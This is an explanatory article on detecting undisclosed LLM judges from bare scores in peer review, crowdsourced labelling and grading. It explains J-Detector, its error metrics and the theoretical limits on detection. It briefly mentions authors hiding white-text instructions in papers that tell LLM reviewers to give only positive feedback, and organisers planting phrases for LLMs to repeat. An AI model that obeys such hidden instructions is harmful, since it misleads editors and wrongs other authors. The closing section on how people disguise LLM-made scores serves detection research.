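# Detecting Whether a Score Was Produced by an LLM Judge

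## What it means to detect an LLM judge

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, compare or rank pieces of work. Developers adopted LLM judges mainly to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive, but the same technique works on scientific papers and student essays. Detecting an LLM judge means working out, from the scores and any other available evidence, whether a model or a person did the judging. The question arises when a score is given under a person's name and nobody has disclosed the use of a model.

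### What a judge takes in and gives back

The candidate is the work being assessed, such as a paper, an essay or a chatbot's answer. The judgment is the score, preference or ranking that the judge gives, excluding any accompanying comments. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) expresses judging as a function, R = P(X, C), where the model P takes a set of candidates X and a context C and returns a result R. The context holds the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. The form of R depends mostly on the number of candidates.

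A judge given one candidate usually returns a score, such as a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 for a conference paper. Many forms require several scores, and each aspect scored is called a dimension. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with five dimensions: soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, an overall rating from 1 to 10, and the reviewer's confidence from 1 to 5.

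When a judge compares two candidates, the result is a preference, for example for the second of two chatbots' explanations of the same tax form. In some formats, the judge also rates the strength of the preference, for instance from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with 0 for a tie. With three or more candidates, the judge can return a ranking, such as B first, then C, then A for three passages that answer a question.

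An LLM judge may explain itself in writing or, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes in its definitions, give only the final score or preference. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers newer judges that use tools, memory and planning to gather evidence for a verdict. Someone who receives only the verdict still sees a number or an ordering, so the detection problem has the same form.

### Where an LLM may stand in for a person

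In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers to comment on and score a submission in their field, and editors use the comments and scores to reach a decision. Venues differ on how much LLM help they allow. ICML, a large machine learning conference, ran two policies side by side in 2026, both reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). One prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but prohibited "Delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs". A reviewer who asks a chatbot what score to give breaks either policy, but nothing on the score form shows that this happened.

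Paid labelling is a less visible setting, but its effects are arguably wider. Companies and researchers pay people, often through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, to rate or categorise material. They then use the labels to train models or to build benchmarks, the fixed tests on which developers compare models. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, acknowledge that LLM labels are sometimes more accurate than human ones, but they worry about tasks such as preference labelling, where the buyer wants to measure human opinion. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that undisclosed LLM use damages a study of human judgment more than a task of looking up facts.

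*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, the contractors were supposed to assess users' prompts and chatbot responses without using AI.

In education, a testing company may score essays by machine and say so. A teacher may also paste an essay into a chatbot and enter the mark it gives as their own, and a student who gets 14 out of 20 has no obvious way to tell whether this happened.

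Li and colleagues give two reasons why it matters whether a score came from an LLM. LLM judges have systematic biases, for example towards longer answers, that have little to do with quality. They can also be manipulated. Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers telling LLM reviewers to give only positive feedback, using white text on a white background that a human reader would never see.

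### Words, judgments and models

People often confuse three separate questions about a review: who wrote the words, who formed the judgment behind them, and which model was involved. If a reviewer reads a paper, settles on a 4, drafts a clumsy review and asks an LLM to fix the English, the result is an AI-rewritten review. Its wording comes from the LLM, but the judgment is still the reviewer's. Another reviewer might ask an LLM for a verdict, copy its 4 into the form and write three plain sentences to go with it. In that case a person wrote the words, but the judgment came from the LLM.

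A text detector estimates from the wording whether an LLM wrote a text. If it works as intended, it flags the first reviewer and passes the second. Under ICML's more permissive policy, however, the first reviewer did nothing wrong and the second broke the rule, so a correct result about who wrote the review can't be used to decide who judged the paper.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) argues that the authorship of a review lies in its ideas, judgments and claims as well as its style. It sorts reviews into human-written, LLM-refined and fully AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale: fully human reviews, human reviews polished by an LLM, LLM reviews that expand on a person's key points, and reviews that an LLM generates from elaborate or basic instructions containing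 no human opinion.

A review that an LLM expands from a person's key points is hard to classify, because the person chose what to criticise and the LLM, with access to the paper, decided how to fill out the criticism. Judgments can be mixed too. One ICML respondent told Kim and colleagues of sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Detection experiments mostly leave such cases out. Li and colleagues define each judgment as either human or LLM, but neither label fits well when a reviewer wavers between a 5 and a 6 until a chatbot says 6.

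Identifying which model did the work is a separate task. Gusev (2026) warns in *Twice-Told Critiques* that a flag from a text detector does not identify the model or show whether it generated the review or only polished it, and that the absence of a flag does not show that a human wrote the review. The model's identity can matter even when the use of an LLM is openly known. For example, a customer who pays for grading by one model may want to know that the supplier has not switched to a cheaper one.

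### Why a bare number defeats a text detector

Text detectors rely on patterns in wording. Some measure how predictable each successive word is to a language model, because LLMs tend to pick likely words. Others learn to distinguish human from LLM text using large collections of both. A review of several hundred words has many places where such patterns can appear, but a score of 6 has none because it is the same character whether a person or an LLM enters it. Zhang and colleagues note that multiple-choice labels also lack the textual features these methods depend on.

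Labelling tasks often ask only for a score, which leaves no text to analyze. In peer review, as Li and colleagues point out, someone who has taken a whole review from an LLM can write "N/A" in the comment box to avoid a text detector. They use the term "judgment detection" for deciding whether a human or an LLM did the judging from the judgments and candidates alone.

### Four kinds of evidence

Patterns in the scores require the least data of any evidence, because they need only the scores themselves. A single 6 reveals very little. But twenty scores from the same reviewer might never drop below 5, or the marks for soundness and presentation might always move together. If LLMs do this more often than people, the pattern is some evidence of an LLM judge. For this reason, Li and colleagues classify judgment groups, which are sets of judgments assumed to come from the same judge. That assumption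 fails when a labeller scores the easy items personally and gives the tedious ones to a chatbot.

A detector can also compare the scores with the work being judged. High scores may look ordinary on their own but suggest an LLM judge if they went to the longest essays regardless of content. J-Detector, built by Li and colleagues, combines this kind of evidence with patterns in the scores themselves. It can work only as long as LLM judges have biases that human judges don't share to the same degree.

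Comparing a judge with others requires several people to assess the same material. Zhang and colleagues have the buyer of the labels also put some of the questions to an LLM, then measure how much two workers agree beyond what the LLM's answers explain. This extra agreement should be much lower among workers who copied an LLM than among those who thought about the questions. Where a review has text, an investigator can also compare its claims with those in LLM reviews of the same paper, as Duarte and colleagues do.

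Some detection methods rely on marks planted in the material before it is judged. At ICML 2026, the organisers hid instructions in the papers for any LLM reading them to include particular phrases in its output. If organisers choose the phrases at random, they can calculate beforehand how rarely an honest reviewer would use them by accident, which is hard to do for a statistical habit. However, this method requires a written review, and finding a planted phrase shows that LLM output got into the review but doesn't establish who chose the score.

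### Counting the errors

A detector can err by missing an LLM judgment or flagging a human one. The counts below are invented and describe a detector run on 1,000 judgments, 100 of them made by LLMs.

| | Flagged as LLM | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judgments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human judgments | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of LLM judgments that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human judgments that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Someone accused will care more about the share of flags that are right, which is 80 of the 125 flags, or 64%. More than a third of the accusations would be false, even though the false positive rate is only 5%.

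F1 combines the share of LLM cases found with the share of flags that are right. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = (2 × 0.80 × 0.64) / (0.80 + 0.64) ≈ 0.71

A perfect detector reaches 1, which papers often print as 100.

The base rate is the share of all judgments that come from LLMs. In the table it is 10%. Suppose it falls to 1% while the detector's true and false positive rates stay the same. Among 10,000 judgments, the detector now flags 80 of the 100 LLM ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 14% of its flags are right, and F1 drops to about 0.24. With a base rate of 50%, 94% of the flags are right and F1 rises to 0.86. An F1 from a test set that is half LLM judgments is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would work at a conference or in a classroom where few people cheat, and in practice nobody knows the base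 rate in advance. F1 can also make a useless detector look better than it is, since one that flags everything gets 0.67 on a half-and-half test set.

Even a low false positive rate can lead to many wrongful accusations when there are many reviews. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000. Saha and colleagues calculate that if every reviewer had followed the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would mean 2,250.

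Most detectors assign each case a number for how LLM-like it looks, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more LLM judgments but also wrongly flags more human ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) describes the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random LLM case above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every LLM case ranks above every human one. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones too low for any responsible organiser to use. Duarte and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

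Total variation distance measures the difference between the judges' score distributions and does not depend on the detector. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. If people give a paper 7 or more in 30% of cases, an LLM does so in 50%, and no other set of scores has a larger gap, the distance is 0.2. No detector that sees only one such score can then have a true positive rate more than 20 percentage points above its false positive rate.

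## J-Detector: telling human from LLM judgments by the scores alone

Li and colleagues introduced judgment detection in September 2025, together with J-Detector and a collection of test data called JD-Bench. When a judge scores each candidate on five dimensions, J-Detector can tell whether the judge was an LLM from four judgments with almost no errors. It makes far more mistakes when the judge gives only one score or preference at a time, as many labelling tasks require.

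### The task in symbols

Li and colleagues write a judgment as j = (j₁, …, j_d), where d is the number of dimensions. A NeurIPS review has d = 5, and a preference between two chatbot answers has d = 1. A judgment group pairs k candidates with their judgments:

G = {(c¹, j¹), (c², j²), …, (cᵏ, jᵏ)}

The group G has one label, 0 if a human judged everything in it and 1 if an LLM did. The classifier f estimates the probability f(G) that the label is 1, and flags the group as LLM-judged when f(G) reaches the threshold τ.

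With k = 1, the classifier has only one judgment to work from. Larger groups are more realistic, since reviewers usually get several papers and labellers work through batches. The definition leaves out information an investigator would often have, such as how long the reviewer took or how they scored papers last year.

### Four collections and twenty LLM judges

JD-Bench takes four existing collections of human judgments and adds LLM judgments of the same kind of material. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA had about 1,000 people in the US rate chatbot responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people compared pairs of responses and said how much better one was. Another collection consists of peer reviews from a dataset that Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*. For *ANTIQUE* (Hashemi,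 Zamani and colleagues, 2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded answers to questions, mostly beginning with "how" or "why", that people had asked on Yahoo! Answers.

| Collection | Candidate | Judgment | Training / test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | A chatbot response | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each 0 to 4 | 62,961 / 21,778 |
| NeurIPS | A research paper | Overall 1 to 10, confidence 1 to 5, and soundness, presentation and contribution 1 to 4 | 63,210 / 62,664 |
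| HelpSteer3 | Two responses to one prompt | A preference from −3 to 3 | 62,880 / 42,317 |
| ANTIQUE | Answers to a question | Relevance from 1 to 4, used to rank three answers | 102,417 / 61,909 |

The LLM judgments come from twenty models. Nine are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other eleven are open-weight models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and two of them, RM-R1 and RISE-Judge, are specialised judges. Li and colleagues wrote one prompt for each collection and gave it to every model. The models had to give a written rationale as well as scores for HelpSteer and ANTIQUE, and a summary, questions and limitations for NeurIPS, but J-Detector gets only the scores.

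### From one review to a verdict on four

Suppose a reviewer gives a NeurIPS submission 3 for soundness, 3 for presentation, 3 for contribution, 7 overall and 4 for confidence. (This example is invented.) J-Detector takes these five scores as input, unchanged.

A parsing program then counts the paper's words, sentences, paragraphs and lists, and measures how varied its vocabulary is and how hard it is to read. It also records how deeply the clauses nest and how often hedges such as "may" or connectives such as "however" appear. Our paper might have 8,200 words and average 23 words per sentence. These measurements describe only the paper, so they can't identify the judge by themselves. They help when combined with the scores, because a 7 for a long, elaborate paper may be more typical of an LLM than a 7 for a short, plain one.

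Next, Li and colleagues have a second LLM, the small open model Qwen3-8B, rate the paper's style, format and wording and fill in the five scores on the review form. They reason that LLM judges share biases, so Qwen's scores roughly indicate what another LLM would have entered. Suppose Qwen gives 3 for soundness, 4 for presentation, 3 for contribution, 7 overall and 4 for confidence. Four of these match the reviewer's scores, which is mild evidence that the reviewer's scores came from an LLM.

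J-Detector combines these numbers into one list and feeds it to a classifier built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the list, such as whether the overall score is at least 6 and then whether the paper has more than 7,000 words. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. Li and colleagues also tried LightGBM and XGBoost, which add trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training the trees takes little computing power compared with running Qwen on every candidate.

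Suppose the forest gives one review a 0.71 probability of coming from an LLM judge. J-Detector converts this to log-odds, ln(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.90. A positive value points to an LLM and a negative one to a human. The same reviewer's other three reviews get probabilities of 0.62, 0.45 and 0.80, or log-odds of 0.49, −0.20 and 1.39. The four log-odds sum to about 2.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.93. At a threshold of 0.5, J-Detector would flag the reviewer as an LLM.

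Adding log-odds is the correct way to combine evidence if the judgments are independent given whether a human or an LLM made them, and if the two were equally likely to begin with. However, a sum ignores patterns across the group. A reviewer who gives a 7 to four very different papers gets the same total as four reviewers who each give one of those papers a 7. J-Detector therefore can't use the most obvious sign of a lazy judge, which is a lack of variation in scores across candidates.

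### Results with four judgments per group

Li and colleagues compare J-Detector with two other approaches. They train RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on labelled examples to separate human from LLM groups, with the scores written out as text. They also show Qwen3-8B the judgments and ask it whether a human or an LLM made them. The table gives F1, with AUROC in brackets, both multiplied by 100.

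| Detector | HelpSteer2 | NeurIPS | HelpSteer3 | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, scores only | 98.1 (99.6) | 96.2 (99.4) | 50.9 (64.5) | 30.0 (56.8) |
| RoBERTa, scores and candidates | 98.1 (99.6) | 96.3 (99.3) | 50.0 (63.4) | 27.6 (56.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to decide | 51.5 (50.3) | 43.9 (50.2) | 50.3 (50.1) | 49.6 (49.9) |
| J-Detector, random forest | 99.5 (100.0) | 97.0 (99.7) | 74.0 (77.0) | 82.6 (90.6) |
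| J-Detector, LightGBM | 99.6 (100.0) | 98.7 (99.9) | 68.1 (73.3) | 85.4 (93.3) |

On HelpSteer2 and NeurIPS, RoBERTa does almost as well as J-Detector, even though it gets no information about the candidates. Its "scores only" input may also contain a question or task description. J-Detector is more useful on HelpSteer3 and ANTIQUE, where RoBERTa performs close to chance.

Still, an F1 of 74.0 on HelpSteer3 is not far above the 67 that labeling every group as LLM-scored would earn on an evenly split test set. Li and colleagues don't state the proportion of LLM judgments, although Qwen's results are about what random guessing would get on an even split. The AUROC of 77.0 is a safer guide, and it means J-Detector rates a human group as more likely to be LLM-scored than an LLM group in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

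Giving RoBERTa the text of the candidates didn't help, and on ANTIQUE it lowered the F1. RoBERTa can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Li and colleagues cut the middle out of long candidates, which removed the information about their original length. RoBERTa would also have to learn any other link between text and score from the raw text, whereas J-Detector is given the length and the other measurements as numbers.

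Qwen did no better when Li and colleagues gave it more help. In one version, it first compared pairs of human and LLM judgments and kept a list of the differences. In another, it also received summary statistics for the whole dataset. Using both the list and the statistics raised F1 on HelpSteer2 from 51.5 to 58.7, which Li and colleagues count as a gain. But AUROC stayed at 50.4, so Qwen was probably just answering "LLM" more often. These tests used only one small model, and a much stronger one might do better.

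### Why five scores reveal more than one

Suppose a judge rates two aspects of each answer as high or low. Humans always give both aspects the same rating, and they rate both high for half of the answers. An LLM also rates each aspect high half the time, but it rates them independently. For either aspect alone, humans and the LLM have identical score distributions, with a total variation distance of 0. Looking at both aspects together makes the judges easy to separate, because half of the LLM's judgments combine a high with a low, which humans never do. The distance between the joint distributions is 0.5.

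Human scores have this sort of structure. In HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness but only 0.06 between helpfulness and verbosity. Human coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4, while complexity averages 1.70. Five scores from 0 to 4 can form 3,125 combinations, and human judgments are concentrated in a small share of these. An LLM that scores complexity a point higher than people do, or whose correctness scores follow helpfulness less closely, will often produce combinations outside that share. A single preference from −3 to 3 has only seven possible values, and both humans and LLMs use them regularly.

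The NeurIPS data allow a direct test of how the number of dimensions affects detection, because the papers stay the same. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five dimensions, F1 dropped from 97.2 to 72.3.

A single score can still reveal a good deal if LLMs use the scale differently from people. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compares two LLMs with human reviewers on manuscripts of differing quality. Human scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. Given only the text, without author names, both LLMs averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A score of 3 is therefore unlikely to have come from either model. A 7 is suspicious for a paper that most people would reject, but people also give strong papers about 7, so the score is ambiguous unless we know how good the paper is. J-Detector doesn't measure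 quality directly and relies instead on Qwen's opinion, which may also be too generous.

In other tasks, LLM scores seem harder to tell from human ones. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM's labels differ from those of a group of human annotators by more than the humans differ among themselves. On film ratings from MovieLens 100K, the LLM was statistically indistinguishable from a person (p = 0.004; in a test of equivalence, a small p-value supports sameness). People's tastes in films vary so much that an LLM's ratings can easily fall within the human range. On PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked political statements, the test didn't establish equivalence (p = 0.155), which isn't proof of a difference.

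### What the detector relies on

Li and colleagues removed inputs in turn to see which ones matter. With groups of 16, removing the linguistic measurements lowered F1 by 5.3%, and removing Qwen's scores as well lowered it by 12.3%. Both kinds of feature helped at every group size they tried. HelpSteer2 and NeurIPS left little room for improvement, so most of the benefit must come from the single-score datasets.

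They then ranked the features by influence on the result. The judge's own scores were among the most influential, with complexity ranking first on HelpSteer2 and confidence first on NeurIPS. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that LLM judges favour complex answers and are overconfident. They also report biases towards length and polished style.

I would not go that far, and the ranking doesn't require it. <br>

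## How much a few scores can reveal, and how disguise reduces it

Besides cutting the number of dimensions, Li and colleagues varied the number of judgments and the fineness of the scale. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9 for one judgment to 85.0 for a group of sixteen. F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7 when they merged the degrees of preference, so that a judge could only pick the first answer, pick the second or call a tie.

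Two of these figures are hard to interpret because they fall below the 67 that a detector could get by flagging everything. It is still clear that J-Detector does better with more judgments, more dimensions and a finer scale.

### A formula for detectability

Li and colleagues combine these factors into a detectability index:

Det = 1 − exp(−β · m · d · log S · Δ²)

- m is the number of judgments in the group.
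- d is the number of dimensions.
- S is the number of possible results. It is 7 for a preference from −3 to 3, and 6 for a ranking of three answers, which can come in six orders. The logarithm is natural.
- Δ is the total variation distance between human and LLM judgments.
- β is a positive constant that depends on the dataset and the model.

The index is 0 when humans and LLMs score identically and approaches 1 as the evidence grows.

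The derivation starts from a standard result about repeated observations. Suppose a judge gives n independent scores, all drawn from a distribution P if the judge is human and Q if it is an LLM. The total variation distance between the two kinds of set is then

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly the best possible detector's errors shrink as scores accumulate. The o(n) term becomes negligible compared with n when n is large. I is minus the logarithm of the smallest value that the sum of P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α) over all scores x can take for α between 0 and 1. If P and Q are identical, the sum is 1 and I is 0. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same result to LLM-written text.

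Li and colleagues then replace n with m · d · log S, which they call the effective observation budget. Each judgment contributes d scores, and a score with S possible values can carry at most log S of information. They also replace I with βΔ², reasoning that Chernoff information grows with the square of the distance. Dropping the remainder gives the index.

For a single preference on the seven-point scale, with β = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the index is 1 − exp(−1.95 × 0.04), or about 0.07, where 1.95 is approximately log 7. For sixteen judgments, the exponent is sixteen times as large and the index rises to 0.71. Halving the distance Δ cancels a fourfold increase in the number of judgments, so if the LLM's scores move closer to human ones and Δ falls to 0.1, the index for sixteen judgments drops to 0.27, the same as for four judgments at Δ = 0.2.

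### Where the formula fails

The index is supposed to approximate the distance between groups of human and LLM judgments. For a single judgment on one dimension, that distance is Δ, so the answer in the example should have been 0.2 instead of 0.07. A larger β would correct this case, but Li and colleagues give no method for choosing β in advance. Their starting formula is also accurate only for large n, and a reviewer may have scored just four papers.

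Replacing I with βΔ² causes a bigger problem, because the distance Δ does not determine the Chernoff information I. Sason (2015) proves in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* that the smallest possible Chernoff information at a given distance is −½ log(1 − Δ²). This is roughly Δ²/2 when Δ is small, and 0.020 when Δ is 0.2. The true value can be much higher than this minimum.

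Two invented cases on the seven-point scale, both with a distance of 0.2, show how far the Chernoff information can exceed Sason's minimum. In the first, people and the LLM only ever answer −1 or 1, but people answer 1 40% of the time and the LLM does so 60% of the time. The Chernoff information then exactly equals the minimum. In the second, both answer 1 80% of the time, but the remaining human answers are all −3 and the LLM's are all 3. The Chernoff information is then 0.22, eleven times the minimum, because a single −3 or 3 is enough to tell whether the judge is a person or the LLM.

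| Judgments in the group | Index (β = 1) | True distance, same answers at different rates | True distance, each judge has a telltale answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The index is the same in both cases because m, d, S and Δ are the same, so no single β can make the index right for both.

The scale term has a different flaw, because S counts every option on the form, even those no one uses. In the first case, deleting the five unused options would not change the evidence, but it would lower the index for sixteen judgments from 0.71 to 0.36. Merging options does remove evidence when people and LLMs differ in how often they express strong preferences, which is a likely reason for the drop on HelpSteer3. But that loss already reduces Δ, so the formula counts it twice.

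Multiplying by d is valid only if every dimension adds separate evidence. But in HelpSteer2, human scores for correctness mostly repeat those for helpfulness. If an LLM's scores overlap in the same way, five dimensions provide far less than five times the evidence of one.

The formula can also underestimate the true distance. In the earlier example, humans always rate two aspects alike and the LLM rates them independently. Δ is 0 when measured one aspect at a time, so the index is 0 for a group of any size. But the true distance for four judgments is 0.94, because the LLM has a one in sixteen chance of giving four matching pairs.

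Judgments within a group can also overlap. If a strict reviewer gives four papers a 3, all four scores reflect the same habit, so they provide less evidence than four independent scores would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their analysis of text to dependent samples, and they require more samples when the dependence is stronger or the dependent batches are larger. Li and colleagues' index doesn't correct for dependence. It gives a fair account of which factors help, but an organiser can't use it to work out how many scores are enough.

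### The limit on any detector

A more general result sets a limit on every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built yet. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the human and LLM distributions. They had text in mind, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, so it applies equally to scores.

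A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the highest values allowed gives the formula. At a TV of 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human judgments can catch at most 21% of LLM ones. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

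Even the best detector may not reach the limit. In the case with telltale answers, the best AUROC for a single judgment is 0.68, which equals the limit, but when both judges use the same two answers it is only 0.60. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the best detector attains the limit for any pair of distributions. Their proof shows this only for the gap between the true and false positive rates at one threshold, which does not determine the whole area under the ROC curve.

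Sadasivan and colleagues draw a pessimistic conclusion because they assume that more advanced LLMs imitate human text more closely. They support this with two experiments. In one, larger neural networks came closer to matching an artificial source of three-token sequences. In the other, text from larger GPT-2 models came closer to web text, after the researchers simplified the vocabulary to five groups of tokens to make the distance measurable. Both experiments involve models that learn to imitate text, so they are weak evidence about an LLM asked to grade an essay.

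In their reply, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a single observation. If two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them. They derive that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, so a distance of 0.1 requires four times as many samples as a distance of 0.2. When they gave a simple text detector two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%.

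*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a corresponding limit for longer texts. Applied to n independent judgments, the limit on AUROC is 1 − ½(1 − TV)²ⁿ. At a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.68 for one judgment, 0.92 for four and almost 1 for sixteen. How close a detector can get to this limit again depends on the kind of difference. To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the best detector needs six judgments in the case with telltale answers and about 33 in the other.

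Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds the two results compatible, since one describes what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other describes how much a detector can gain from whatever difference remains. He adds that more evidence can't make the best possible detector worse, but that guaranteeing its errors shrink towards zero requires further assumptions about how the two sources differ.

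In judgment detection, the number of available scores is often the tighter constraint. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a Twitter account, which may have very many posts to examine. But a conference reviewer leaves only a handful of judgments, and a student who suspects a chatbot graded an essay has only one score to examine.

### Human judges who score like an LLM

Both results treat the human distribution as known and fixed. Schnell objects that no single distribution of human writing exists, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write differently. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) raises a similar problem for student essays. Scores also vary between people, as in the film ratings that He and colleagues tested.

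A detector with a low false positive rate across all reviewers may still regularly and wrongly flag a lenient human reviewer who gives a 7 to almost everything, as some LLMs do. Collecting more judgments would make the problem worse, because each additional 7 adds to the evidence against the reviewer. The extra data would help only if the detector could compare the reviewer with other lenient people, or with scores the same person gave before LLMs were available.

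### Stronger judges and mixed judges

Li and colleagues ranked the twenty LLM judges in JD-Bench by how easily J-Detector recognised them, averaging over group sizes. Commercial models were generally harder to detect than open-weight ones, with GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku among the closest to human judges. Within the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones. Specialised judges and models trained to reason step by step were also harder to detect than standard models.

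Li and colleagues then compared each model's detectability with its score on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Models with higher scores tended to be harder to detect. The researchers suggest that models' judgments become more like human ones as the models become better aligned with human values.

That explanation is plausible, but a correlation across twenty models can't establish it. Models that people prefer also tend to be newer, larger and commercial, and any of these traits could be responsible. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, is among the hardest to detect, which is difficult to explain by capability alone. LMArena also measures how much people like a model's answers, not how the model grades answers written by others.

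None of the twenty judges dates from 2026. If the pattern has continued, the leading models of 2026 should be harder to detect from their scores than most of those in JD-Bench, and the published F1 figures are too high for them. But better judges don't necessarily score more like people. Human reviewers miss errors and disagree with one another, so a model that caught the errors and gave the same paper the same score every time would be a better judge but might be easier to recognise. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly note that when an LLM writes better than people, its text has a different distribution from theirs.

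A detector also has to work when its user doesn't know which LLM produced the judgments. Li and colleagues tested this by mixing judgments from two, three, five or ten randomly chosen LLMs in both the training and the test data. On HelpSteer2, F1 fell from 99.8 to 66.9 with ten LLMs. If half of the judgments in that test set were human, labeling every judgment as LLM-produced would have done about as well. F1 fell relatively little on NeurIPS, which Li and colleagues attribute to biases that LLM judges share when they review papers.

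Mixing judgments from different LLMs can hide how each one differs from people. Suppose people prefer the second of two answers half the time, one LLM prefers it 60% of the time, and another 40%. Each LLM is at a distance of 0.1 from the human judges, but an equal mixture of the two matches them exactly, so a single preference from the mixture gives no information about whether the judge is human. A long run of judgments from either LLM would still lean one way, but J-Detector can't use that lean because it assesses judgments one at a time.

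The near-perfect results on HelpSteer2 were therefore obtained under favourable conditions, because the detector was trained on scores from the same LLM it had to detect. An organiser who doesn't know how many different chatbots reviewers use should expect less accurate detection.

### What it costs to hide

Any change that brings LLM scores closer to human ones, or leaves fewer of them to examine, weakens detection, whether or not the change is deliberate. Li and colleagues used one prompt per dataset, and a person who words the request differently may get a different spread of scores from the same model. Adjusting an LLM's score after reading the paper also weakens the signal, but part of the judgment is then human.

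The total variation distance between the LLM's score distribution and the human one equals the smallest share of the LLM's scores that someone would have to change to make the two distributions match. At a distance of 0.2, a complete disguise requires changing at least one score in five. Changing one in ten could at best halve the distance, which would quadruple the number of judgments a detector needs, according to Chakraborty and colleagues' formula.

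A detector that also examines the candidates can still catch disguised scores that match the overall spread of human scores. Suppose an LLM gives a 7 to strong and weak papers alike. Lowering some of these scores at random could produce a human-looking mix of 4s and 7s, but some weak papers would keep their 7s and some strong ones would drop to 4s. To lower the right scores, a person would have to read the papers and judge which ones other people would mark down, and using the LLM was supposed to save that work.

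A person can hide the use of an LLM in a written review by rewording it without changing its meaning, but changing a score from 7 to 4 changes the verdict. If the change has nothing to do with the paper, it harms the paper's authors. Similarly, a company that buys altered labels gets noisier data. The person hiding the LLM has little to lose from altering scores carelessly unless somebody checks their quality, for example by including questions with known answers.

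Disguise can occasionally improve a judgment. If an LLM is too generous to weak papers and the reviewer lowers exactly those scores, the LLM's involvement is harder to detect and the scores are more useful. The reviewer may still have broken a rule against using LLMs, but the LLM's bias no longer distorts the scores.

A person can also reduce the evidence by using an LLM for only part of the work. Suppose a reviewer scores four papers personally and gives two to a chatbot. If J-Detector assigns log-odds of 0.9 to each LLM judgment and −0.5 to each human one, the total is −0.2, and J-Detector classifies the whole group as human. The reviewer still has to judge four papers, so this disguise limits how much work the LLM can save.

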